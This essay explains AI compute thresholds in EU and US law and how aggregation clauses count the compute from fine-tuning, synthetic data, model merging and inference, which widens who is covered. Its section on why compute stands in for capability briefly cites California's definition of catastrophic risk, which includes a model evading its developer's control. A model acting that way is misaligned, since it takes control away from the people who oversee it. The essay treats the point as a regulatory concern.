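# Anti-circumvention and aggregation clauses in AI compute rules, and how they widen who is covered

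## Compute thresholds and the clauses that protect them from evasion

Several AI laws impose most of their duties only when a model's training used more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. The European Union, California and New York all use compute thresholds, and a bill in the US Congress would set a federal one.

A fixed compute threshold gives developers a reason to stay just under it. They might train in separate stages, start from an existing model, train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or divide the work among several companies. Drafters have therefore added clauses that count the compute from these pieces together. Most of these clauses apply whether a developer split the work to escape the law or for ordinary engineering reasons, so they can also cover people lawmakers did not have in mind.

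### Counting operations

Computers train a model by repeating simple arithmetic a huge number of times. One step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these steps, not the speed at which they are performed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article by Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. The totals are so large that statutes write them as powers of ten, which makes the differences between them easy to underestimate. For example, 10^26 is ten times 10^25 and a thousand times 10^23.

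There are two standard ways to estimate the total. One starts from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments it reads in training). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

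The other way starts from the hardware:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical top speed that the chips achieve in practice.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the first formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The second formula gives about the same total if the developer used 16,000 chips for 65 days (about 5.6 million seconds), each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation. That total is well over the EU's upper threshold and roughly a third of the American one.

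Neither formula specifies which computation to count. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage of training on broad data, while some laws count much more. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, thought that exact accuracy was not critical because training compute grows by orders of magnitude. That is fair for a model at 10^27, but for one at 9 × 10^25, the choice of what to count determines whether the law applies.

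### The thresholds in December 2026

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the first working compute threshold. It provided for reporting on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. State laws now set the American thresholds that have legal force.

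| Rule | Threshold | Duties above it | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (an indicative figure in the Commission's guidelines) | Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack | Applies since August 2025 |
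| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Large developers publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; due to start in January 2027 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; larger developers face audits as well | Bill, not law |

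The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a threshold of 10^23, together with a test of whether the model can generate language, images or video, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. This threshold is unrelated to the biological threshold in the American order. Above 10^25, the top threshold, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and the model becomes a systemic-risk model.

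In California, anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. Under the definitions reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it.

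The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word and adds more tiers. A large frontier developer has, with its affiliates, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. It must publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly outside audit and register with the Commerce Department. A developer with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending is "very large" and must also retain a government-licensed body to assess its safety measures continuously.

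LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July and has gone no further than referral to House committees. Representative Lori Trahan has since released a revised version, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count it among three serious frontier bills in Congress, with the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws. An earlier federal proposal, the June draft of the Great American AI Act, might have done so. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a three-year clause in that draft that would have restricted the states, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the language could displace three state laws on frontier developers. The state thresholds remain in place for now, and their number may grow, since the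 Future of Privacy Forum also reported that Illinois had passed a frontier-model bill.

### Why compute stands in for capability

Legislators worry about what a model might do. California's definition of catastrophic risk lists expert help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. Nobody can observe such abilities before the model exists, and tests on a finished model are often narrow and imprecise, so legislators use training compute as a stand-in for the abilities themselves.

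Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the best-known case for compute thresholds and later reworked it with Leonie Koessler. The case rests on scaling laws, the observation that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as its training compute rises. Its practical abilities also improve, though less smoothly. Pistillo and colleagues recount that early versions of GPT-3 could hardly add or multiply until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Compute is also a practical legal test because a developer can calculate it before training starts and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design.

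Compute also tracks cost. Heim assumed a price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip and called that optimistic. At that price, with the chip speed and utilisation of the example above, 10^26 operations cost about $125 million and 10^25 about $12.5 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. At these costs, no university laboratory would cross the higher threshold by accident.

Heim also thought that a compute threshold is hard to evade. Developers already use compute as efficiently as they can, so a developer who cuts it further to avoid a rule gets a weaker and presumably less dangerous model. Splitting a run across cloud providers, so that no provider handles a total above the threshold, is difficult in practice. If the threshold is just above today's models and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, the developer has to find more than ten providers with enough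 capacity and coordinate them without anyone noticing.

This holds as long as methods stay the same, but they change. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reviews techniques that maintain or raise a model's capabilities while using less training compute. It estimates that reusing an existing model to train a new one can reduce training compute by up to about a factor of ten. Letting a finished model use 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can replace a factor of about 100 in training compute. Training methods also improve. Pistillo and colleagues cite research estimating that, for language models, these improvements are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that pace, a developer needs only a tenth of the compute after two and a half years, so a model trained at 10^25 can then match one that took 10^26 at the start.

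The threshold is under-inclusive because it misses models that are as capable as those above it. Evasion is possible only because of this gap. If compute tracked capability perfectly, a developer who stayed under the threshold would have a weaker model, and that would not be a concern. The threshold is also over-inclusive. A wasteful training run can use 10^26 operations to produce a mediocre model, and a level of ability that looks alarming today may be less worrying once defences have caught up. To address both errors, the US House of Representatives bill requires the official in charge to set the threshold so that it covers developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and excludes others. But the official may only raise it, so regulators could correct for over-inclusion but could not lower the threshold as training methods improve.

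Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, criticized compute thresholds for the first of these errors in a 2024 paper on their limits. In a passage quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, she objects that thresholds don't count the many techniques that dramatically improve performance without adding to the training total. They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who says that a threshold gives developers an incentive to get a model under it, whether or not the model becomes any safer.

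Defenders usually reply that a threshold is only a first filter. Heim would use it to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, then use evaluations to decide what happens to them. He sees the threshold's crudeness as an advantage, because a very large training run is a reason for caution even about dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

This reply answers the worry about over-inclusion, provided the rules allow a closer look at models above the threshold. The EU's rules do, because crossing 10^25 operations creates only a presumption, and the developer can argue that its model does not belong in the top tier. California's rules include no second look at capability. Any model that crosses 10^26 operations is a frontier model, and the only further filter is the developer's revenue. The reply is much weaker against Hooker's objection, because a capable model that stays under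 the threshold never reaches the second stage, however good the evaluations there may be. The protective clauses are meant to close that gap.

### Anti-circumvention clauses and aggregation rules

An anti-circumvention clause is meant to stop people from arranging their affairs to stay outside a rule. It can explicitly forbid arrangements made for that purpose. In compute law, it is more often an aggregation rule, which adds separate runs, models, purchases or companies together before comparing the total with the threshold.

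California has two aggregation rules. The first adds the compute from the original training run to the compute from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on less data; reinforcement learning is training by reward.) Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and later spends 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Each job is below the threshold, but their sum, 1.1 × 10^26, exceeds it. The second rule adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's before applying the $500 million test.

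Neither rule depends on the developer's motive, which makes enforcement easier because regulators do not have to prove intent. But the developer in the example may have added the second stage only because reinforcement learning improves models, and the law treats it the same way as an evader. The result may be scope expansion, in which a rule covers more people, models or activities than its stated target.

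### Three kinds of widening

Scope expansion can mean quite different things in practice, and the same two-stage model shows how.

If its developer already has a flagship model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the company is a frontier developer with or without the aggregation rule. The rule adds one more model to the company's list, so it must publish one more report, which will be written by staff who have done this before.

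If the two-stage model is the only one the company has, the company is a frontier developer only because of the rule, and it has to set up reporting from scratch. Under the federal bill it would also face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, with every further day counting as a new violation. The affiliate rule can have a similar effect one tier up, where a small developer with a rich parent company takes on the duties of a large developer.

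A third company stops at 9 × 10^25 and never crosses the threshold, but it still needs a record of every later round of training to know that it hasn't. Under the EU's rules, it also needs to record the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by an AI model. That computation counts toward the total even though generating data is not training in the ordinary sense. The rules therefore extend to more activities and require more records, which a count of covered models or companies would miss.

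### Growth under a fixed number

Coverage also widens without changes to the rules, as developers use more compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, a developer using a tenth of a threshold's compute would reach it in 17 to 20 months. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP and none known to be above 10^26. Any model whose main training run alone has since exceeded either threshold would be covered even without an anti-evasion clause.

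To separate the clause's effect from that of growth, we can compare which models in the same set the law covers with and without the clause. The difference is due to the clause. If the clause then stays unchanged for a year, any additional models covered are due to growth, except those that exceed the threshold only because of the clause.

Many of these clauses mainly affect when a developer is covered, because growth in its compute would eventually take it over the threshold anyway. In the two-stage example, the aggregation rule multiplies the total by 11/7, or about 1.6. A developer whose compute grows four- to fivefold a year would grow by that factor in three to four months, so the rule covers it about that much earlier. If its compute only doubles each year, the rule covers it about eight months earlier. A clause that corrected for the full tenfold saving from model reuse would bring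 coverage forward by 17 to 20 months at four- to fivefold growth.

For a company at the front of the field, then, such a clause mostly changes when the rules start to apply. A company that trains one model at 7 × 10^25 operations, keeps adding to it and never builds a bigger one would become a frontier developer only because of the clause, since growth elsewhere in the industry will not push it over the threshold.

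## Counting all the compute behind one model

California adds the compute from a developer's later training of a model to the compute from the original training run. The EU also counts the compute used to produce some of the training data and the compute used to make any older model whose weights (its trained parameters) went into the new one.

Article 51 of the AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 for the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model, but doesn't define "cumulative". The explanation is in recital 111, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide the reading of an EU law. The total covers any work meant to make the model more capable before its deployment. The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

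The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) then set out working rules. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, and it bases its enforcement on the guidelines. It gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

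The Commission does not seem to have revised the guidelines in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to both 28 April and 18 July 2026, but describes the same 10^23 criterion as the 2025 text. At the start of May 2026, the Commission's page still listed only the version of 18 July 2025. The July date is probably that version's date with the wrong year. The EU did amend the Act itself in 2026, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, but none of the changes Mayer Brown lists affects the compute threshold.

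### One model for its whole life

To add up the compute behind a model, a provider has to know where that model begins and ends. The Commission draws the boundary broadly. A model begins with the large pre-training run and includes everything the provider later does to it, or pays someone else to do, before and after release, so a new version counts as the same model. The Commission takes this approach because developers merge models, compress them and train them on each other's outputs, which often leaves no clear point where one model ends and the next begins.

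Counting the compute used for updates toward the original model's total prevents a developer from resetting the count by giving an update a new name. If a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then releases three updates of 4 × 10^23 each, the third brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25, over the 10^25 threshold.

The same rule also saves providers work, because they keep one set of technical documentation up to date for all versions of a model instead of starting a new set with each release. Counting all versions as one model can therefore put a developer in the top tier while reducing the number of models it has to document.

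The Commission expects a provider below the threshold to monitor its compute throughout the model's life, including after release. This is in some tension with recital 111, which refers to work done before deployment. The two are consistent if each update counts as work done before that update's own deployment, which seems the natural reading for a model that its provider keeps retraining. A provider could still argue that the count stops at first release, and only the Court could settle this.

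Work by an outside company falls under a separate test, which compares the new compute with one third of the original model's.

### What goes into the total

The Commission's general rule is that providers count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This rule looks at the compute's effect, whereas recital 111 looks at its purpose, so they can give different answers. For example, a failed experiment meets the purpose test if the developer ran it to improve the model. The guidelines exclude its compute because the model gains nothing from the experiment except what the staff learned.

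Any compute that directly updates the model's parameters counts. Compute used to generate synthetic data also counts if the data is not publicly accessible, even for samples the developer discards. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100, since it needed them to find the ten. A developer that merges or averages the weights of several models, or starts a new model from old weights, adds the compute that trained those weights.

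The list of exclusions is longer:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public data
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses)
- exploratory research, and synthetic data experiments that fail and whose results the developer discards
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
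- training the parent model in distillation
- repeating calculations during training only to save memory

The Commission has kept the right to change this list as techniques develop.

All of this applies only at the upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At the lower threshold of 10^23, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates parameters. A small company that trains a model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP and uses another 2 × 10^22 to generate private training data therefore stays below 10^23, although its total under the wider count would be 1.1 × 10^23. This spares many small developers the most demanding bookkeeping, which falls only on those who might plausibly reach 10^25.

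### A model near the threshold

Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, one trillion of them synthetic. The standard formula gives

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six for training, so a generator of the same size uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If the developer counts only the trillion tokens it kept, generation adds 2 × 10^23 FLOP and the total is 9.2 × 10^24. If it generated ten trillion tokens, kept the best tenth and counts all ten trillion, generation adds 2 × 10^24 and the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which puts the model over the threshold.

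Whether the developer falls in the top tier depends on how selectively it filters the tokens it generates. After training, it has 10^24 FLOP left before it reaches the top tier, enough to generate five trillion tokens. It enters the top tier if it keeps fewer than one token in five. This makes some sense, because heavy filtering is a way of turning compute into better data.

If the developer made the trillion tokens it trained on publicly accessible, the guidelines as worded would exclude the whole 2 × 10^24 from the count. The total would fall back to 9 × 10^24 without any change in what the model can do. Few companies would give valuable training data to their rivals just to avoid a notification, though one close to the threshold might consider it.

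Merging models can produce larger jumps. Two separately trained models at 6 × 10^24 FLOP each are well below the threshold. If their developer averages their weights into a single model, the compute for both is added together, so the new model starts at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The averaging adds almost no compute. Without this rule, a developer could stay below the threshold by training a large model in halves and joining them afterwards. However, the evidence below suggests that the joined model is usually less capable than one trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP from the start.

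The Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider judges accurate to within 30%. An estimate of 9.2 × 10^24 could stand for a true figure between about 6.4 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25. The discarded tokens made a difference of about 20%, which is within the error the Commission tolerates. The margin covers honest uncertainty, and a provider may not use it to omit a category that it knows should count. Even so, an inspector would find it hard to tell a deliberate omission of this size from a rough estimate.

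A provider must first estimate its compute before the large pre-training run. If it expects to cross 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the amount to two significant figures and explaining how it calculated it. If it expects to stay below the threshold, it must still keep tracking its compute. The developer in the example can train on about 1.7 trillion more tokens before crossing the threshold, or fewer if it also generates private data.

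When a provider contests its model's top-tier status, the Commission considers how far the total exceeds 10^25, along with evidence such as benchmark scores, so a model that barely crossed the threshold because of discarded data would have a reasonable case. But the burden of proof is on the provider, and the top-tier duties apply until the Commission accepts the argument, so a small developer would have to do the safety work before learning whether it was required.

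### A narrower way to count

Before the Commission settled these rules, its Joint Research Centre, which gives it scientific advice, brought in outside experts. One of the resulting studies, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, deals entirely with how to count compute. In it, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) recommend including computation by default and then allowing specific exclusions. They argue that training methods change too fast for a regulator to list in advance everything that should count.

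In doubtful cases, they propose counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that are made specifically for that model and depend on its current state.

Counting only parameter updates would miss almost all the compute that went into AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took a search of about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, more than 500 times the roughly 10^11 FLOP used to train on that move. The search counts under the study's test because the positions it produced were tailored to the program's skill at that moment and would have been much less useful for training anything else.

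Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate ordinary synthetic data. A developer can store the data, sell it or train a different model on it, so they regard generating it as closer to preparing a dataset than to training. They also doubt that anyone could count the compute reliably. One developer might generate ten answers to get a good one and another a hundred, so identical data can take very different amounts of compute to produce. Developers also often use other companies' models. UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, drew on 17 models, many of them with undisclosed compute use.

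The Commission handled varying effort by counting the compute used to generate every sample, including discarded ones. It could hardly have excluded synthetic data, because recital 111 names it. But the rule works poorly for private data that a developer buys. As the guidelines are worded, the compute used to generate that data counts toward the buyer's total, but the buyer may be unable to find out how many samples the seller discarded. To comply with a rule meant to stop developers from moving compute out of the training run, the buyer therefore needs records from firms that don't train models.

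The two approaches compare as follows.

| Computation | Commission guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Further training by the same provider | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, with discarded samples | Excluded if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | Excluded | Excluded |
| Merging the weights of several models | All the training behind the weights counts | The same, with any shared base model counted once |
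| Joining existing models as parts of a larger one | All the training behind the weights counts | Only the part with the most compute counts |
| Training a reward model | Excluded | Excluded, unless it and the main model train each other |
| Evaluations and failed experiments | Excluded | Excluded |

The study finds that merging models generally yields diminishing returns, so a full count overstates what the merged model can do. If the two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP both grew out of one base model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the study's method counts the base once and gives 5 + 1 + 1, or 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which keeps the merged model below the threshold. The Commission's wording is compatible with that reading, since the shared operations took place only once, but doesn't settle the point. Some large developers already routinely merge parallel branches of training, so the counting method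 affects developers who aren't trying to evade the rules.

The gap is widest for mixture-of-experts models, which consist of several sub-networks and use only some of them for each token. When a developer builds one by joining existing models, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the compute of the largest component. A model built from ten models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would then count as 9 × 10^24 FLOP, although the developer used ten times that amount. They concede that developers could hide compute this way, but they saw no evidence in 2025 that anyone would, and they suggest returning to the full sum if someone does. The Commission's rule prevents this from the start, but it also covers some combined models that are no more capable than their best component.

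#### Error margins and workarounds

Erben and colleagues would also require every provider to estimate its compute both from the model's design and from its hardware. In a comparison of 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A difference of that size matters more for the model in the example than the synthetic data did. If the design formula gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware records give 1.4 times as much, the hardware estimate is 1.26 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would take the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two, which is 1.06 × 10^25. An annex to their study calls for the harmonic mean instead, which is 1.05 × 10^25. The Commission lets providers choose one method. A provider that had done both calculations could hardly justify reporting only the lower figure, because the gap exceeds the 30% margin, but providers are not required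 to do both.

Taking the geometric mean still leaves an error of about 18% in a typical case. The study rounds this up to 20% and, on that basis, proposes that a provider need not track in detail operations that together make up less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asks. This would relieve developers of much of the bookkeeping, but it would also cancel the effect of some anti-evasion rules. In the example, generating the ten trillion tokens accounts for 18% of the total, so even if synthetic data counted in principle, the developer could leave out the item that takes the total over the threshold. Erben and colleagues defend the allowance by arguing that thresholds work in factors of ten, but this again is little help when a model is close to a threshold.

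Most broadly, the study warns that each definition of cumulative compute gives developers a reason to design training methods that meet its wording but defeat its purpose, so regulators would have to keep rewriting it. A poorly designed counting rule could also discourage honest developers from using helpful techniques. The study gives the example of merging, which adds more to the compute total than to the model's abilities.

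### How much compute comes after pre-training

Counting later training changes little if later training is cheap. For most of the history of large language models it was. Erben and colleagues estimate the cost of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, for Meta's Llama 3 405B. They assume 9,000 training steps with 16,000 examples each and 1,000 tokens per example:

9,000 × 16,000 × 1,000 × 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

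Pre-training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so this stage added about 1%. For R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, the Chinese company DeepSeek then used around 20% of its compute budget on work after pre-training. Erben and colleagues write that they would probably not have foreseen this a year earlier.

If later training makes up a share *s* of a model's total compute, the cumulative rule changes whether the model is covered only when its pre-training compute lies between (1 − *s*) × 10^25 and 10^25. That range starts at 9.9 × 10^24 for a share of 1% and at 8 × 10^24 for 20%. At 50%, it would start at 5 × 10^24. The clause therefore covers more models as developers devote a larger share of compute to reinforcement learning, even if its text stays the same.

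Most developers don't publish the split, so the width of the band today is hard to establish. Llama 3 405B dates from 2024 and R1 from January 2025. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the share can be large enough to matter.

Some of the most effective later training uses too little compute to make a real difference to any count. In research that the study cites, a model with 1.3 billion parameters rose from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. The study's own example is Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2 after a round of preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. That round used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one part in 80,000 of the compute that had gone into the original model. The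 cumulative rule works well for later training that uses a lot of compute, but it doesn't change who is covered when a developer finds an improvement that needs very little.

### Counting compute that a developer saved

Pistillo and Villalobos would address this gap by adjusting the threshold. One of their proposals concerns model expansion, in which a developer takes a trained model, adds new untrained parameters and continues training. The enlarged model learns faster than a model of the same size trained from scratch, because part of it is already trained. The experiments they review found compute savings of 20% to 76%.

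They identify two ways a developer could use this method to avoid a threshold. First, the original training and the expansion might each stay below the threshold although their sum exceeds it. This no longer works in the EU, because the Commission's guidelines, which appeared after their paper, count the compute behind any weights that a new model starts from. Second, the method might save enough compute to keep even the sum below the threshold. For that case they suggest a lower threshold for expanded models, 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 5 × 10^25 in the United States, or 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 for a more cautious regulator.

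If expansion saves a share *s* of the compute, a model that would have taken 10^25 FLOP from scratch takes (1 − *s*) × 10^25. A saving of 50% gives the proposal's main figure of 5 × 10^24, and a saving of 76% gives 2.4 × 10^24, which is rounded down to 2 × 10^24 in the cautious version. But a single lower threshold also covers developers that save less than assumed. If a developer saved only 20% and used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the proposal would cover its model, even though the same model would have taken about 6.3 × 10^24 from scratch, well below the normal threshold. Under the cautious version, a developer with the same saving would be covered for a model that would have taken only 2.5 × 10^24 from scratch, a quarter of the compute that the Act treats as a sign of high-impact capabilities.

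There is also little evidence for the savings in large models. The top figure of 76% comes from an image-recognition model. The same method saved 39% on BERT-Base and 60% on a small GPT model, both tiny by current standards. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure such savings.

A more basic difficulty is that this proposal adds hypothetical operations to the total, because it depends on how much compute a model would have needed if it had been built another way. The Commission's rules add up operations that were performed, which an inspector can check against the chips used and the hours they ran. The proposal also singles out one way of saving compute. A developer that halves its compute by expanding an old model loses the ordinary threshold, while one that halves it with a better training algorithm keeps it, although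 the resulting models may be equally capable.

### Counting the compute behind each answer

Pistillo and Villalobos's other proposal is to count inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs. A finished model can use extra compute on each request, for example by writing many answers and picking the best. They would convert any unusually large amount of inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and add that to the total.

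They start from a baseline. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, in the proportions that make best use of training compute, normally needs around 10^11 for a request. If its developer raises that a thousandfold, to 10^14, the saving of about a factor of 100 in training compute would make the model count as 10^26, far over the EU's threshold. (Their own illustration uses 10^15 and calls it three orders of magnitude above the baseline, when it is four.)

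Pistillo and Villalobos have two doubts about the idea. The first is that heavy inference may be an unattractive way to escape a rule, because it makes every answer more expensive. That seemed more plausible before reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 made long, costly answers an ordinary product. The second doubt, which has held up better, is that a regulator would have to watch a great many models. In mathematics and coding, increasing inference compute by five to six orders of magnitude can replace three to four orders of magnitude of training compute, so the regulator would have to watch models trained with 10^22 FLOP or less. Pistillo and Villalobos count hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP alone.

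It is also unclear whether this compute should be attributed to the developer or the user. A model's training total is fixed and known to its developer, but its inference compute depends on how someone uses it, and that person may be a customer. If a customer asks a small model the same question a thousand times and keeps the best answer, the proposal could make it a systemic-risk model even though its developer did nothing. Erben and colleagues exclude such use because it happens downstream and the threshold applies to developers. They would count the same techniques when a developer builds them into training, as AlphaGo Zero's did. This limits the count to compute the developer controls, but it leaves a capable small model below the threshold no matter how much compute its users use for each answer.

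## Fine-tuning a model that someone else built

Adding up one company's training stages is fairly uncontroversial. Deciding what to count is harder when one company trains a model, called the base model, and another company trains it further. The second company benefits from compute it didn't pay for, and it may know little about how the first company made the base model.

Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate the concern about evasion with a developer whose model was trained with less compute than the threshold and who wants a better one. Training a new model from scratch would cross the threshold, so the developer keeps training the old model on broad, general-purpose data. Each run uses less compute than the threshold, but together they exceed it. A developer that starts from an open model, whose weights anyone can download, doesn't have to pay for the first run.

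Most people who change another organisation's model, known as downstream modifiers, aren't trying to evade the rules. At the end of 2024, the public model library Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute that went into the base model, and sometimes less than 0.01%. If a law added all later training to the base model's total, anyone who briefly fine-tuned a very large open model would have a model above the threshold. Drafters have therefore looked for a minimum amount of fine-tuning below which the modifier takes on no duties.

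### The 15% proposal

Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to distinguish ordinary fine-tuning from retraining presented as fine-tuning. They decided that fine-tuning should count toward a threshold once it is large enough to give a model new general capabilities, and they looked for the smallest increase in compute that produces a measurable improvement.

Their data come from the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study of how a language model's performance depends on its size and training data. The study measured test loss, a model's average error when it predicts text it hasn't seen. Pistillo and Villalobos put the random variation in that loss at about 1% (one standard deviation), so they require a fall of about 2% to be 95% certain that a model has really improved. In the scaling law they use, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. Total compute must therefore grow by a factor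 of

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

which is an increase of 14.4%. They round this up to 15% to avoid false positives. Under their proposal, fine-tuning counts toward the threshold only if it exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the model, whether in one round or in several rounds together.

The paper's summary presents 14.4% as a result about fine-tuning, but the figure comes from a calculation that treats the extra training as more pre-training, not from a fine-tuning experiment. That treatment is reasonable for disguised retraining, since a developer trying to evade a threshold would probably use the same kind of broad data, but it is a poor guide to fine-tuning on a small, carefully chosen dataset. The paper's chart shows three families of models, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, whose developers used less than 10% extra compute. Pistillo and Villalobos take the chart as evidence that fine-tuning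 can change capabilities significantly, particularly in narrow tasks. They also cite a method that drastically improved performance for between 0.1% and 1% of the cost of pre-training.

The 2% figure is also the smallest fall in loss that researchers can reliably detect, and it has no particular connection to danger. If less noisy tests halved the standard deviation, a 1% fall would be detectable and the same formula would give about 7% instead of 14.4%, so the legal threshold would move even though the models were no more or less risky.

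A 15% minimum would make a difference only for models near the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and adds 10% more in fine-tuning. The total is 1.045 × 10^26, just above the American threshold of 10^26. California counts all of it, but the 15% rule would exclude the fine-tuning and keep the model below the threshold. Fine-tuning of about 15% can take a model over 10^26 only if the base model used at least 8.7 × 10^25 operations.

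Pistillo and Villalobos give a much lower figure, writing that their rule would bring in models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 operations. But such a model would need another 8.5 × 10^25, more than five times its original compute, to reach the threshold. They seem to have taken 15% of the threshold instead of 15% of the model's own compute. They use the figure to argue that the rule would be easy to enforce, because fewer than ten developers had models that large at the end of 2024. The mistake doesn't hurt this argument, since even fewer developers would have been near 8.7 × 10^25. But their proposal was for President Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force, and the state laws that followed set no percentage.

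### SB 1047 and its derivatives

California's legislature tried fixed thresholds instead. Its 2024 bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have regulated "covered models" trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, under the final text a company that fine-tuned a covered model would have created a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

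The bill also defined four kinds of "covered model derivative":

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy that someone had changed after training by a method other than fine-tuning
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million
- a copy combined with other software

The last kind would have included almost any commercial product with a covered model inside it.

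These categories determined who was responsible. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, an explainer on an early draft, said that people who built on an existing model had no obligations, because all the requirements fell on the original developer. Open-source developers objected because they can't see who changes their published weights or recall the copies, so they would have had to guard against changes made by strangers. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can watch how customers adapt it and cut them off.

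A high fine-tuning threshold made this problem worse, because each increase would have freed some modifiers from the law and left the original developer responsible for more of what other people did. At the price assumed earlier, $125 million for 10^26 operations, a modifier would have had to spend about $37.5 million on compute before its version became a new covered model. Almost every modification of an open model costs far less.

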